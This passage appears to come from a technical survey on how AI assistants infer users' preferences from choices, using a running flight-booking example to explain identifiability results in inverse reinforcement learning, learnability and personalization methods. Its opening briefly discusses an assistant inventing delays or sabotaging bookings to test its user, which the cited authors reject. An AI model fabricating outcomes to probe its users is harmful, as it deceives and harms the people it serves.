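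Even where the test works, an assistant could hardly use it, because it would have to invent delays or sabotage bookings to find out whether its user is sensible. Biechy and colleagues say that fabricating outcomes "should be strictly prohibited", and that 16 failures in a row would frustrate people and drive them away. They want such tests only in low-stakes settings, with the user's consent and real evidence the user can check. For example, a travel assistant could show the user Y's actual delay record and see whether they change their mind. A user who doesn't change their mind may have confirmation bias, or may have collected a lot of Y's frequent-flyer points. Biechy and colleagues list habits, changing goals and attitudes to risk as alternative explanations, but their guarantee assumes a model that includes none of these.

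### What response times add

Some behavior models assume less about a user's errors but need another kind of data. *Time will tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2018; journal version 2021), for example, uses the time people take to choose.

Choice frequencies alone don't reveal a user's preferences unless one assumes something about the errors. Let V be the difference in utility between options A and B that the user feels at the moment of choice. V varies between occasions, the user takes A whenever V is positive, and the user's real preference is the average of V. Suppose V is +1 on 70 percent of occasions and −3 on the other 30 percent. The user takes A 70 percent of the time, but the average of V is 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2, so B is slightly better for the user. The logit rule excludes such cases by assuming that errors of any given size are equally likely in both directions.

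Now add the assumption that people decide faster when the felt difference is larger. The user in the example chooses B quickly, because a difference of 3 is easy to feel, and chooses A slowly. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer prove that A is at least as good as B if A is ahead at every deadline, meaning that for every time t, the user has chosen A within t seconds at least as often as B. The proof rests on a standard formula for an average:

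average of V = the integral over all z > 0 of [P(V ≥ z) − P(V ≤ −z)].

Each deadline corresponds to some size z of felt difference, because the choices made before the deadline are exactly those where the difference was at least z. If A is ahead at every deadline, the bracket is never negative, so the average cannot be negative. In the example, B is ahead at early deadlines, when only the quick choices have been made, and A overtakes it later. The condition therefore fails, so the observer rightly draws no conclusion from the 70 percent.

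If errors are symmetric, response times can rank two flights that the user has never seen together. The observer repeatedly offers each flight against the same alternative, one that both flights usually beat, and finds the response time within which the user chooses that flight in half of all trials. The flight with the shorter time is the better one, because its typical advantage over the alternative is larger.

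The method replaces an assumption about errors with one about speed, which may be no safer for a person using an app. A slow choice could result from a close decision, a long page of flight details or a phone call. Response times also don't help identify the self-defeating traveler. If that traveler rejects the better flight more quickly when its advantage is larger, both the choices and the response times match those of the thrifty traveler.

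### How wrong the behavior model can be

No behavior model is exactly true of a real person, so a designer needs to know which errors do harm. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, answer this for sequences of actions, where an algorithm infers a reward function from what a person does in each situation. They suppose that the algorithm assumes one behavior model while the person follows another. They count the error as harmless if every reward function the algorithm might infer is equivalent to the true one. Equivalent can mean that both functions have the same best courses of action or, more strictly, that they rank all courses of action the same way.

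An algorithm that assumes strict maximization tolerates no discrepancy between that assumption and the person's actual behavior, whether it has to find the best courses of action or recover the whole ranking. An algorithm that assumes the logit rule still finds the best courses of action as long as the person, in every situation, picks the best action more often than any other and sometimes picks each of the others. This condition is close to the assumption about errors that Chambers and colleagues use for single choices, and Skalse and Abate prove that it is both necessary and sufficient. If the algorithm has to recover the whole ranking, the only error it tolerates is a wrong value of β, the parameter for how decisive the person is.

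The flight example shows how easily a designer can lose even this tolerance. Suppose a user has w = 0.75 and β = 2, but the assistant assumes that β is 1. The user chooses A over B 88 percent of the time. From this the assistant infers a utility difference of 2, and therefore that w = 1 and the user places no value on time. The mistake comes from the convention that the weights on price and time add up to 1. If the assistant drops the convention and also uses the choice between G and H, where the user picks G about 8 percent of the time, it infers a weight of 1.5 on price and 0.5 on time. Both weights are twice their true size, but their ratio is correct, so the assistant gets the value of an hour right.

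Errors about the world are more serious than errors about decisiveness. Suppose the user's choices show that a ticket on airline X is worth 10 to them on average, when X is on time 80 percent of the time. The choices reveal only this average, so an on-time trip could be worth 10 + k and a late one 10 − 4k for any number k, because 0.8 × k − 0.2 × 4k = 0. If the on-time rate falls to 79 percent, the ticket is worth 10 − 0.05k, which is 9.95 if k is 1, but −40 if k is 1,000 and +60 if k is −1,000.

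Skalse and Abate prove a general version of this. If the consequences of actions differ even slightly between the setting where an algorithm learns a reward function and the setting where it uses that function, some reward functions that fit the behavior equally well differ in the new setting by the maximum that Skalse and Abate's distance measure allows. The same holds if the discount factor (how much less a reward counts for each step it lies in the future) differs between the settings. The ambiguity also makes an algorithm fail if it stays in its original setting but is wrong about the consequences of actions there. All three standard behavior models in the field have this weakness.

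These are worst cases. A designer can limit k, and therefore the error, by assuming that a late arrival cannot be hundreds of times as important to the user as the ticket. Skalse and Abate discount another of their negative results on similar grounds. The result is that, under any model in which small changes in preference cause small changes in behavior, a slight error in measuring the behavior can turn the inferred preference into its opposite. But their proof uses people who are nearly indifferent to everything, and they expect such people to be rare.

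### What a correction is evidence of

Assistants that converse with users seldom see a clean choice between two options. More often the user reads an answer and replies with something like "make it shorter" or "show the derivation". Wang, Lizhanhao and colleagues (2026), in *UPSHIFT*, base a personalization method on a simple premise about such corrections. If R is the user's satisfaction with a response, then over all messages that contain feedback,

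average of [R(response after the feedback) − R(response before it)] > 0.

This assumption is much weaker than the logit rule because it requires only that corrections improve the answers on average, without specifying how likely each correction is. It is still a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann describe, since a self-defeating user would ask for changes that make the answers worse.

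The method records a language model's activations (the numbers it computes while writing) for the first answer in a conversation and for an answer after feedback. It subtracts one from the other, averages the differences over the user's past conversations, and adds the average to the activations when the model answers a new question. Wang and colleagues reason that topics and tasks vary between conversations, so what remains after averaging should reflect the user's lasting preferences.

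The paper lists several exceptions to its premise. The model may misunderstand the feedback, so that the revision is no better. A follow-up message may correct a fact or move on to the next step of a task instead of asking for a revision. The user's goals may change during the conversation. Preferences may also depend on the task, so averaging across tasks can cancel them out. Another exception, which the paper does not list, is that users may misjudge what they would like.

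Wang and colleagues tested the method on 40 simulated users, each played by a language model given a real person's professional profile. On new topics, a judge model that had read the same profile preferred the adjusted answers. The best version gained about 240 Elo points, equivalent to winning roughly four comparisons in five. But in a check on five users, adjustments from a user's own conversations beat those from other users' conversations by only 32 to 105 points, so much of the gain may have come from changes that most of the simulated users liked. Because the simulated user and the judge worked from the same profile, the experiment could show that the method recovers what the profile suggests, but not that real people's corrections lead to answers they like better.

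Averaging also cannot separate a preference from a circumstance that recurs as regularly, such as an employer's $300 limit on fares. An employee who would gladly pay more for a faster flight may ask for a cheaper one on every work trip. Each correction leads to a booking that the employee can get reimbursed, so the premise holds every time, but the average strongly suggests a preference for cheap flights.

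## What choices the record must contain

An employee's work trips may never reveal whether they like cheap flights or are only keeping to the employer's $300 limit. A single holiday booking could reveal it, because the limit doesn't apply to holidays. So even a designer who knows exactly how users turn preferences into behavior needs a record that covers enough different situations. For some settings, researchers have proved exactly how different the situations have to be.

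### Why one environment is not enough

Suppose airline X runs a loyalty program with two levels, silver and gold. Every flight on X moves a traveler up a level, and every flight on its rival Y moves them down one. One traveler, who cares only about status, always flies X. This record does not determine how much the traveler values silver compared with gold.

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of working backward from such a sequence of actions to the reward function behind it. An *environment* consists of the possible states (here no status, silver and gold), the available actions, and the probability of each next state given the current state and action. A *policy* says what the person does in each state. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) characterized all the reward functions for which an observed policy is optimal, and pointed out that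 there is a large set of them. For rewards that depend only on the state, Amin and Singh restate the condition as

(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every action a.

R lists the reward of each state, γ is the discount factor, and I is the identity matrix. P_π contains the probabilities of moving between states under the observed policy, and P_a contains the corresponding probabilities for someone who always takes action a. The product (I − γP_π)⁻¹R is the total discounted reward that the person can expect from each state. The inequality therefore means that no other action would lead to states with a higher expected total.

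If having no status is worth 0 and gold is worth 1, any value of silver from 0 to 1 satisfies the condition. So does a reward function that gives every state the same value, because a person who doesn't care about status might as well fly X. Ng and Russell suggest picking the reward function that makes the observed policy look best compared with the alternatives, but nothing in the record shows that this choice is right.

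Amin and Singh instead let the observer watch the same person in further environments. Each environment adds inequalities, and the true reward function has to satisfy them all. Suppose an experimenter could change the program for one trip, after which all status expires. X now gives silver for certain, while Y gives gold with probability p and otherwise nothing. The traveler flies X if silver is worth more than p. The experimenter starts with p at 1/2 and then always moves it to the middle of the remaining range of possible values for silver. Each experiment halves that range, so seven experiments narrow it to a width of 1/128.

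Amin and Singh prove that an experimenter who can choose any transition probabilities for a fixed set of states and actions can recover the reward function with a small, logarithmic number of experiments. The recovery is as complete as behavior allows, up to a change of units and an added constant. The experiments cannot rule out complete indifference, so an algorithm that misjudges an indifferent person still counts as successful under the paper's definition. If only certain environments are available, a greedy algorithm that picks the most informative one at each step comes close to the best possible selection.

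### Every reward function that fits one policy

An assistant can't rewrite a loyalty program, and its user makes mistakes. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, ask what an observer can learn about a noisy chooser from environments as they come. Their person maximizes total discounted reward plus λ times the entropy of their choices, which measures how evenly they spread their choices over the actions. Such a person follows the logit rule, but applies it to long-run value instead of immediate reward:

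π(a|s) = exp((Q(s,a) − V(s)) / λ)

Q(s,a) = f(s,a) + γ × (average of V over next states).

Here f(s,a) is the immediate reward for taking action a in state s, and Q(s,a) adds the discounted value of what comes next. The value of the state itself is V(s) = λ log Σ exp(Q(s,a)/λ), with the sum over all actions. A larger λ means noisier choices, so λ plays the role of 1/β. Solving for the reward gives

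f(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) + V(s) − γ × (average of V over next states).

The observer knows π, λ, γ and the transition probabilities, but not V. Cao and colleagues prove that for any function v the observer substitutes for V, the formula yields exactly one reward function that produces policy π and has v as its value function.

The rearrangement above is one half of the proof. For the other half, take the reward function built from v and let g be the difference between its true value function and v, divided by λ. Substituting into the definition of V shows that exp(g(s)) is an average of terms that are each at most exp(γ × the largest g). The largest g is therefore at most γ times itself, and since γ is below 1, it cannot be positive. By the same argument, the smallest g cannot be negative. So g is zero everywhere, and v is the true value function.

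Counting the unknowns gives the same result. With two states and two actions there are four rewards, but the policy supplies only one independent number per state, because the probabilities of the two actions add to 1. This leaves one undetermined number per state.

Reduce the loyalty program to a single level of status, which a traveler gains by flying X and loses by flying Y. The traveler now has λ = 1 and γ = 0.5, may also care which airline they fly, and takes X on 73 percent of trips whether or not they have status. Two of the many compatible reward functions are:

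| | No status, fly X | No status, fly Y | Status, fly X | Status, fly Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The fan (v = 0 in both states) | −0.31 | −1.31 | −0.31 | −1.31 |
| The collector (v = 0 without status, 2 with it) | −1.31 | −1.31 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

The fan enjoys a flight on X by 1 more than a flight on another airline and gets nothing from status. The collector finds the airlines equally good but gains 2 on every trip taken with status. An assistant that only has to predict next month's booking can ignore the difference. But on the traveler's last trip before moving to a city that X doesn't serve, the fan should still fly X, while the collector should take the cheaper flight.

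### Recovering the reward from two environments

Now suppose X freezes its program, so that nobody gains or loses status. The fan still flies X 73 percent of the time. The collector has no status to gain and flies X half the time, so their choices during the freeze distinguish the two.

Cao and colleagues' second theorem says when this works in general. If one reward function produced policy π₁ in one environment and π₂ in another, both versions of the formula must give the same f. Setting them equal gives, for every state and action,

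λ log(π₁/π₂) = [v₂ − γ₂ × (average next v₂)] − [v₁ − γ₁ × (average next v₁)].

These are linear equations in the unknown values v₁ and v₂. Cao and colleagues call a pair of environments *value-distinguishing* if the two brackets can be equal for every state and action only when v₁ or v₂ is constant. For such a pair, the observer can either recover the reward function up to an added constant or conclude that no reward function fits both policies. The environments may differ in transition probabilities, discount factor or both.

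Two environments are typically enough because the noise shows how strongly the person prefers one action to another, whereas Amin and Singh need several well-chosen environments. But the observer must know λ, or the theorem also leaves the scale of the reward function undetermined.

The definition of value-distinguishing is hard to check directly, because it concerns all possible functions v₁ and v₂. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, replace it with a calculation that any linear algebra program can do. For each action a, let T₁(a) and T₂(a) be the matrices of transition probabilities in the two environments. Place I − γ₁T₁(a) beside I − γ₂T₂(a), and stack the results for all actions. With |S| states, the reward function is identified up to a constant if and only if the stacked matrix has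 rank

2|S| − 1.

The rank is the size of the largest set of rows in which no row is a linear combination of the others. It is always less than 2|S|, because adding a constant to every reward leaves behavior unchanged.

For the traveler with γ = 0.5, the normal program supplies the first two columns and the frozen program the last two:

| State and airline flown | v₁, no status | v₁, status | v₂, no status | v₂, status |
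|---|---|---|---|---|
| No status, X | 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| No status, Y | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Status, X | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Status, Y | −0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

Subtracting the Y row from the X row gives (0.5, −0.5, 0, 0) in both states. Each row is therefore a linear combination of the other three, but not of any two. The rank is 3, which equals 2 × 2 − 1, so the two programs together identify the reward function. If the traveler had faced the normal program twice, the last two columns would have repeated the first two and the rank would have been 2.

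Rolland and colleagues also simplify the condition for two people who share a reward function and an environment but differ in patience, so that it depends only on whether actions change the transitions enough. In the normal program they do, so a collector whose discount factor rises from 0.50 to 0.51 is distinguishable in principle from a fan. In practice, the collector would fly X 73.5 percent of the time instead of 73.1, and telling the two apart with a 5 percent error rate would take over 100,000 trips. With the freeze, it takes a few dozen. Cao and colleagues warn about this problem, which they call poor conditioning of the linear equations. Rolland and colleagues add that small errors in estimated transition probabilities can change the rank, and they give a separate condition for that case.

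### Variables the user cannot influence

If we replace status with the weather, which is clear or stormy whichever airline the traveler books, the rows for X and Y become identical, so the rank is at most 2 and the condition fails. Rolland and colleagues prove that if any part of the state evolves only according to its own previous value, observing any number of people or environments will not identify the reward function, even if that part evolves differently in each environment.

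A traveler's dislike of storms lowers the value of every available action by the same amount, so a traveler who hates storms and one who doesn't mind them can make identical bookings forever. Their bookings may still show whether they prefer a particular option in a storm, since that is a comparison between actions.

This ambiguity is often harmless. Skalse and colleagues catalogue the ambiguities that different kinds of data leave, so that a designer can check whether the remaining ambiguity matters for the intended use. An assistant that only picks the airline doesn't need to know how much its user dislikes storms, but one that can move the trip to a calmer month does, because the choice of month affects the weather the user will face.

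Rolland and colleagues offer two ways around the negative result. A designer can restrict the reward to a weighted sum of known features, as the flight formula does with price and time. The weights are easier to identify when there are fewer features. Alternatively, the designer can seek only the best policy for one particular new environment, without identifying the reward. Rolland and colleagues give a condition for this too, on the observed environments and the new one.

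### From unlimited records to finite ones

These theorems treat the policy as known, which requires an unlimited record. Chambers and colleagues start from finitely many choices between two options. The conditions described earlier require sufficiently varied menus and a closed class of locally strict preferences. Under those conditions, any preference in the class that fits the record so far approaches the user's own as the choices accumulate. The preferences need not be transitive.

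For users who sometimes err, the menus are drawn at random instead of following a designed sequence. The distribution must give every region of the option space some chance of appearing, and the user must almost never be indifferent between the two options on offer. The preference that contradicts the fewest choices then converges to the true one with probability approaching 1. The observer does not need to know the error rates or the distribution of the menus.

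Chambers, Echenique and Lambert (2023), in *Recovering utility*, show that the class need not be closed if all users agree on certain comparisons. They study gambles over money and assume that nobody prefers a gamble that pays less in every circumstance. A suitable sequence of finite experiments then recovers any continuous preference of this kind. The flight formula implies a similar agreement, since no user with a weight between 0 and 1 prefers a flight that is both slower and more expensive.

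### Why utility is harder to recover than a ranking

A user may prefer a nonstop flight to a slow connection, and a slow connection to being stranded overnight. An assistant can't decide from that ranking alone whether to book a fast connection with a 10 percent chance of being stranded. The decision depends on how strongly the user prefers each outcome to the next, so the assistant needs a utility function.

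Recovering the ranking doesn't guarantee a good estimate of utility. Suppose an assistant knows a user's ranking of flights perfectly and, after k choices, represents it by

u_k = 1 − cost/k.

Each of these functions ranks every pair of flights correctly. But as k grows, the utility of every flight approaches 1, so the estimates converge to the utility function of a user who is indifferent among all flights. *Recovering utility* gives an example of the same problem for preferences over gambles. The utility functions in that example keep a fixed overall size, so a designer can't prevent the problem just by standardizing the size.

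Fixing the utilities of two payments prevents the scale from drifting. Chambers and colleagues set the utility of the smallest possible payment to 0 and that of the largest to 1. They prove that, for a broad family of preferences over gambles, if the estimated rankings converge to the true one, the estimated utilities converge too. The estimates of the person's attitude to risk then also converge to the correct ones. Measuring every gamble by its certainty equivalent, the sure payment that the person considers equally good, also solves the problem because it leaves no arbitrary scale that could drift.

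When choices are noisy, the bound on the error can shrink slowly. For options with d numerical features and utilities that don't change too steeply, it shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/(2d)), where n is the number of choices. With four features, halving the bound takes 256 times as many choices. This is an upper bound, and the system may need far fewer choices if the user follows a simple formula.

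### What it means for preferences to be learnable

Learning theory gives an exact condition for when a fixed number of choices is enough for every user whose preference belongs to a given class. The condition uses the Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, which measures how flexible the class is. A class of preferences *shatters* a set of menus if, for every possible pattern of answers, some preference in the class produces that pattern. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set that the class shatters, or infinity if there is no largest.

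The flight users with a single weight w have a VC dimension of 1. Some take A and others take B, so they shatter that menu. They don't shatter A-or-B together with G-or-H, because no weight produces the answers B and H. The same holds for any two menus, since two cutoffs divide the weights into at most three groups and shattering two menus requires four patterns of answers. For preferences with T freely chosen weights, the VC dimension lies between T − 1 and T + 1, according to *Learning Time Dependent Choice* (Chase and Prasad, 2018). Chase and Prasad also show that the dimension grows only with the logarithm of T if the weights follow one of the standard formulas for discounting future payoffs.

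A class is *learnable* if a single learning rule works for all its users. This means that for any ε and δ, there is a number n such that after n choices, with probability at least 1 − δ, the rule's guess disagrees with the user on at most a fraction ε of menus. The same n must work for every user in the class and every distribution from which the menus might come.

Under some mild technical conditions, a class is learnable if and only if its VC dimension is finite. *PAC Learning, VC Dimension, and the Arithmetic Hierarchy* (2014) credits this theorem to Blumer, Ehrenfeucht, Haussler and Warmuth.

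To see why an infinite dimension rules out learning, take any n and a set of 2n shattered menus. After n choices, at least half of the menus are still unseen, and every pattern of answers to them belongs to some user in the class. Averaged over all these users, any guess is wrong on half of the unseen menus. If the dimension is a finite number d, the number of possible patterns grows much more slowly than the number of conceivable ones, so the record soon eliminates most wrong guesses. The best learning rule needs a number of choices proportional to

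(d + log(1/δ)) / ε.

The theorem has the necessary-and-sufficient form that a theory of preference recognition needs, but "learnable" means less here than it usually does. The guess only has to be right on menus from the same distribution as those in the record. Suppose every recorded menu asks the user to pay between $90 and $110 to save an hour. A user who values an hour at $20 and one who values it at $80 would both always refuse, so a rule that predicts refusal is always right. That rule can't be used to tell whether either user would pay $50.

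The error measure also gives every menu equal weight, so an assistant that meets the 5 percent limit could make all its mistakes on the few bookings that matter most. The definition assumes that the user belongs to the class and never makes mistakes. It does not account for how long the learning rule takes to compute.

In one respect, though, learnability may be a stronger condition than an assistant needs, because the same sample size n has to work for every user. Chambers and colleagues' result for noisy choosers holds even for classes with infinite VC dimension. If the result's other conditions are met, the estimate converges for each user, but some users may need far more choices than others, and the designer can't say in advance how many will be enough.

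### When the system picks the options

The assistant, rather than a neutral experimenter, usually decides which flights the user sees, and it has strong reason to show the ones it predicts the user will like.

Suppose that after the user takes A over B, the assistant concludes that they prefer cheap flights and hides everything above $300. The remaining flights all take about six hours and differ only in price, so a strict maximizer takes the cheapest one every time, whether w is 0.51 or 0.99. After 50 bookings, an assistant that only counts choices will report that the user chose the cheapest flight 50 times out of 50, but one that applies Bayes' rule to the menus will have learned nothing since the first choice, because every weight still possible after that choice makes each of those bookings certain.

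Noisy choices don't help here, even though they reveal more than error-free ones in other cases. When flights differ only in price, a logit user's choices depend on the product of w and the decisiveness parameter β. A user with w = 0.9 and β = 1 therefore has the same choice probabilities as one with w = 0.6 and β = 1.5, even though the first values an hour at about $11 and the second at about $67.

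This filter violates the assumptions of both finite-data theorems. The menus leave out whole regions of the option space, which Chambers and colleagues' theorem for random menus doesn't allow in general. The assistant also bases each menu on earlier choices, so the menus are not independent draws from a fixed distribution. Routine testing won't reveal the problem, because an assistant that always predicts the cheapest flight will score perfectly on the menus it shows.

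To restore the missing variation, the assistant has to offer some flights that it predicts the user won't choose, which it could do at random. Suppose the menus' cutoff weights are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the user never errs, and the goal is to predict 95 percent of new choices correctly with 95 percent confidence. Any weight that fits the record will be accurate enough unless every cutoff has missed a stretch of length 0.05 just above or just below the true weight. After n menus, the probability of that is at most 2 × 0.95ⁿ, so 72 random menus are enough.

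An assistant that designs its menus needs only four answers. It puts each cutoff in the middle of the remaining range, so four answers narrow the range to a width of 1/16, and a guess at the midpoint is off by at most 1/32. Chase and Prasad find a similar advantage for preferences over payoffs at different times. When the learner can ask about any pair of options, even a naive algorithm does much better than the guarantees for random menus. They find it much harder to prove an advantage for a learner that receives random menus and can only choose which ones to ask about.

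### Choosing questions with many preferences at once

Halving works because the flight user has one unknown weight. A request for medical advice or help with a proof may involve 20 to 30 kinds of preference, such as tone, rigor and level of detail, but each user typically cares about only two to four. *Cold-Start Personalization via Training-Free Priors from Structured World Models* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes Pep, a program for users the assistant knows nothing about yet.

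Pep first learns from other people's complete preference profiles which preferences tend to go together. It summarizes a new user by a few hidden numbers and keeps a probability distribution over them. In one version, it chooses each question for the largest expected reduction in uncertainty about these numbers. After each answer, it uses Bayes' rule to update the distribution, which also updates its predictions about preferences the user hasn't been asked about. In one example, a user who rejected a conversational tone next got a question about formal definitions, while a user who wanted that tone got one about humor. After five questions, Pep passes its predicted profile to a language model, which writes the response.

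Bose and colleagues tested Pep on simulated users in four domains. On their scale, 0 is the score of a response written without any information about the user, and 100 that of a response written from the user's true profile:

| | Medicine | Mathematics | Social reasoning | Common sense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average profile, no questions | 73 | 74 | 82 | 72 |
| Reinforcement learning | 71 | 76 | 71 | 55 |
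| Pep | 77 | 80 | 87 | 78 |

The reinforcement learning system was an 8-billion-parameter language model trained to ask questions using only the quality of the final response as feedback. Pep has about 10,000 parameters and averaged 80.8, compared with 68.5 for the larger system. When two users gave different answers to the same question, Pep asked them different follow-up questions 39 to 62 percent of the time. The larger system did so at most 28 percent of the time, and on the mathematics problems it asked everyone the same questions.

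Giving every user the average profile, without asking any questions, scored 75.5 on average. Pep's five questions added only about 5 points, and the reinforcement learning system scored lower on average than that. Bose and colleagues also cite an evaluation of frontier models in which 29 percent of attempts to ask about preferences made the response fit the user worse than a generic one.

Pep's questions also differ from the bookings in this section by asking for preferences directly. The simulated users know what they want and can state it on a fixed scale, but real users often can't. In the paper's opening example, a pregnant woman asks about a headache and doesn't know that she should avoid ibuprofen. Bose and colleagues say that Pep doesn't help people form preferences they haven't considered.

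Choosing the questions well helped only a little. With five questions, Pep closed 24 percent of the gap between the average profile and the user's true one. A version that asked at random closed 21 percent, and one more random question made up the difference. But when the researchers removed what Pep had learned about which preferences go together, its predictions stayed close to the average profile however many questions it asked. So most of the benefit of asking came from using other people's profiles to infer the preferences Pep never asked about.

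## What other users' choices can add

Pep learned from other people's complete profiles, but most systems never get one. They get a few choices from each of many users, and have to infer from these what users have in common and how the current user differs.

### Features that everyone shares

The usual model extends the flight formula. The utility of response a to request x for user i is

u_i(x, a) = λ_i1 × φ_1(x, a) + … + λ_iJ × φ_J(x, a).

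Each φ is a feature of the response, and λ_i is the list of weights that user i puts on the J features. In the flight example, the features were price and time, and the assistant already had them. A language assistant usually has to learn the features too, from all users' choices together. Once it has them, it needs only J weights for each new user.

Suppose one feature measures how concise a response is, and a second counts its worked examples. Users with weights (1, 0) and (2, 0) both like concise responses and don't care about worked examples. If the system has wrongly learned to count diagrams as the second feature, neither user's choices will reveal the mistake, because both give that feature zero weight. If the second user's weights are (0, 2) instead, that user's choices will reveal it.

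The mistake matters when a new user has weights (1, 1). If the system knows the utilities of the users with (1, 0) and (0, 2), the new user's utility is the first user's plus half the second's, and the system only has to find those two multipliers. If it knows only the users with (1, 0) and (2, 0), no combination of their utilities gives the new user's, so the system has to learn from the new user alone that worked examples matter and how to recognize one.

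More generally, suppose the system has the earlier users' exact utilities. It can write every possible newcomer's utility as a weighted sum of theirs if and only if their weight vectors span all J dimensions. If the vectors span, any newcomer's weight vector is a weighted sum of the earlier users' vectors, and the newcomer's utility is the same weighted sum of their utilities. If they don't, some direction is perpendicular to all of them. Changing the features along that direction would not affect any earlier user's choices, but it would change the utility of a newcomer whose weights point that way.

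### Kang's user-diversity condition

*Personalized Alignment Revisited* (Kang, 2026) claims to give a necessary and sufficient condition for learning efficiently with this model, and the condition also concerns how varied the users are. The users form a fixed, finite group. In each round, a random user makes a random request, the system shows several responses, and the user picks one by the logit rule. The system then refits the features and everyone's weights to all the choices so far. A reference model, the language model before personalization, supplies the responses, and the system makes those with high estimated utility more likely. Regret here counts only the system's top-ranked response.

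Two assumptions apply throughout. Compactness roughly requires that the candidate features and weights form a closed and bounded set, and that utilities vary continuously across it. The reward gap assumption requires that, for every candidate in the set and practically every user and request, the best response beats all others by at least a fixed amount Δ.

The gap assumption is stronger than it looks. Take the flight user who sees only the menus A or B and G or H, and set Δ at 0.1. The two flights in the first menu differ in cost by |4w − 2| and those in the second by |7w − 4|. The assumption therefore excludes users with weights between 0.475 and 0.525 or between about 0.557 and 0.586. Three ranges of weights remain, one for each row of the earlier table. If the menus' cutoffs were spread from 0 to 1, every weight would be close to some cutoff and the assumption would exclude everyone.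 Kang defends the assumption by pointing out that human judges often disagree about close comparisons, so a model may reasonably ignore differences that small.

What remains is much easier to learn, because the system only has to pick the right pattern of recommendations from a finite list, without finding the exact weights. The list is finite because two candidates that recommend different responses must differ in utility by at least Δ/2 somewhere, and a compact set cannot contain infinitely many candidates that far apart. The smallest regret that any wrong pattern causes is therefore some positive number ε.

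The diversity condition concerns candidates with nearly correct weights and wrong features. Let g be the error in the features for a given response. User i experiences this error as a change in utility of λ_i · g, the sum of the errors multiplied by that user's weights. Define the visibility of the error as

D = average of (λ_i · g)² over users, requests and responses.

The condition concerns candidates whose weights lie within a distance r of the true ones but whose recommendations leave users worse off by at least ε on average. The lowest visibility among these candidates must stay above some positive number as r shrinks to zero. This rules out harmful errors in the features that are almost invisible to the users.

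Kang also gives a simpler condition that guarantees this one. It requires the average of the matrices λ_i λ_iᵀ to have full rank, which means that the users' weight vectors span all J dimensions. If two equally common users have weights (1, 0) and (2, 0), the error g = (0, 1) gives D = 0, so the matrix doesn't have full rank. If their weights are (1, 0) and (0, 2), the same error gives D = (0² + 2²)/2 = 2.

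The paper's first theorem says that if the diversity condition holds, total regret never exceeds a fixed bound, however long the system runs. The probability that the system's recommendations still cause any regret after t rounds is at most

2N × exp(−ct),

where N measures the size of the set of candidates and c is a positive constant. These probabilities shrink so quickly that their sum over all rounds is finite.

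The second theorem applies to every system that keeps the probability of each response within a fixed factor of the reference model's. If the condition fails, such a system's worst-case total regret after T rounds is at least a constant times log T. Even if we accept the theorem as stated, it implies that learning is slower, not impossible. The logarithm only doubles between a thousand rounds and a million, so the average regret per request could still fall to zero. The theorem is much weaker than the two-candidate bound for identical records, which no amount of data reduces.

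### Why the condition cannot fail

The compactness and gap assumptions already imply the diversity condition. Suppose they hold but the condition fails. Then there is a sequence of pairs, each with a true explanation and a wrong candidate, in which the weights get ever closer and the feature errors get ever less visible, but the candidate always causes a regret of at least ε. A user's utilities under the two explanations can differ only because of the weights or the features, and both differences vanish along the sequence. By compactness, a subsequence converges to a pair of explanations that give every user the same utilities and recommend the same responses, so the regret at the limit is zero. But regret varies continuously under the gap assumption, so the regret at the limit must also be at least ε, which is a contradiction.

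The example with weights (1, 0) and (2, 0) shows this without any limits. Neither user can see an error in the second feature, but the error doesn't hurt them, because the system only has to serve the users whose choices it observed.

Kang proves nearly all of this in an appendix. One lemma shows that the two assumptions alone guarantee a measurable difference in how well the true explanation and any harmful candidate fit the data, and Kang notes there that this needs no extra diversity assumption. Another theorem shows that such a difference exists if and only if the diversity condition holds. The May 2026 preprint doesn't combine these results. If both proofs are right, the bounded-regret theorem holds without the diversity condition, and the theorem about slower learning applies to no case.

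The paper's result for fixed datasets supports the same point. In that result, the expected regret after fitting n recorded comparisons falls exponentially in n, so reaching a regret of η takes a number of comparisons proportional to log(1/η). The theorem assumes compactness, the gap and comparisons drawn from the reference model, but not diversity. Yet the paper's conclusion calls diversity necessary and sufficient for this rate too.

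Kang's simulations couldn't have revealed the problem, because none of them tested a population in which diversity failed. Ten simulated users with ten features made choices for 400,000 rounds, in one run at each of three settings. Regret became rare early on, as the theorem predicts, but even in the best run the last mistake came after more than 100,000 rounds, or about 10,000 choices per user. So a fixed bound on total regret can be far too large to help a user with a short history.

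Diversity among earlier users matters for newcomers, as the (1, 1) example shows. Kang compares the condition to similar ones in transfer learning, the study of how training on some tasks helps with others. There, the later task can differ from all the earlier ones. In a version of the theorem about users who arrive after the features have been learned, the condition could fail.

### Starting from what earlier users wanted

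Earlier users' choices can help even when the system already knows the features, because they show which weights are common. Suppose past bookings show that half of all travelers have w = 0.9 and the other half have w = 0.2. Under the logit rule, the first group chooses flight A over B 83 percent of the time and the second group 23 percent. When a new traveler chooses A once, the probability that they belong to the first group rises from 50 to 78 percent. If they choose it three times in a row, the probability reaches 98 percent.

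The same shortcut misleads the system about unusual users. A traveler with w = 0.5 values an hour at $100 and takes A half the time. A system that allows for only the two known groups would eventually settle on w = 0.2, which corresponds to $400 an hour, and more bookings would increase the probability it assigns to that estimate. Language models can make a similar mistake when they rely on stereotypes about a user's group.

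Puech, Salakhutdinov and Bertsimas (2026), in *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users*, tested a system that starts with no data and builds up this kind of prior knowledge. Students arrive one after another, and each asks a tutor 24 questions. The system answers each question in two of six teaching styles, such as rigorous proof or worked examples, and the student chooses between the two answers. After each session, the system updates its estimate of the mix of preferences among students and uses that estimate as the starting point for the next student.

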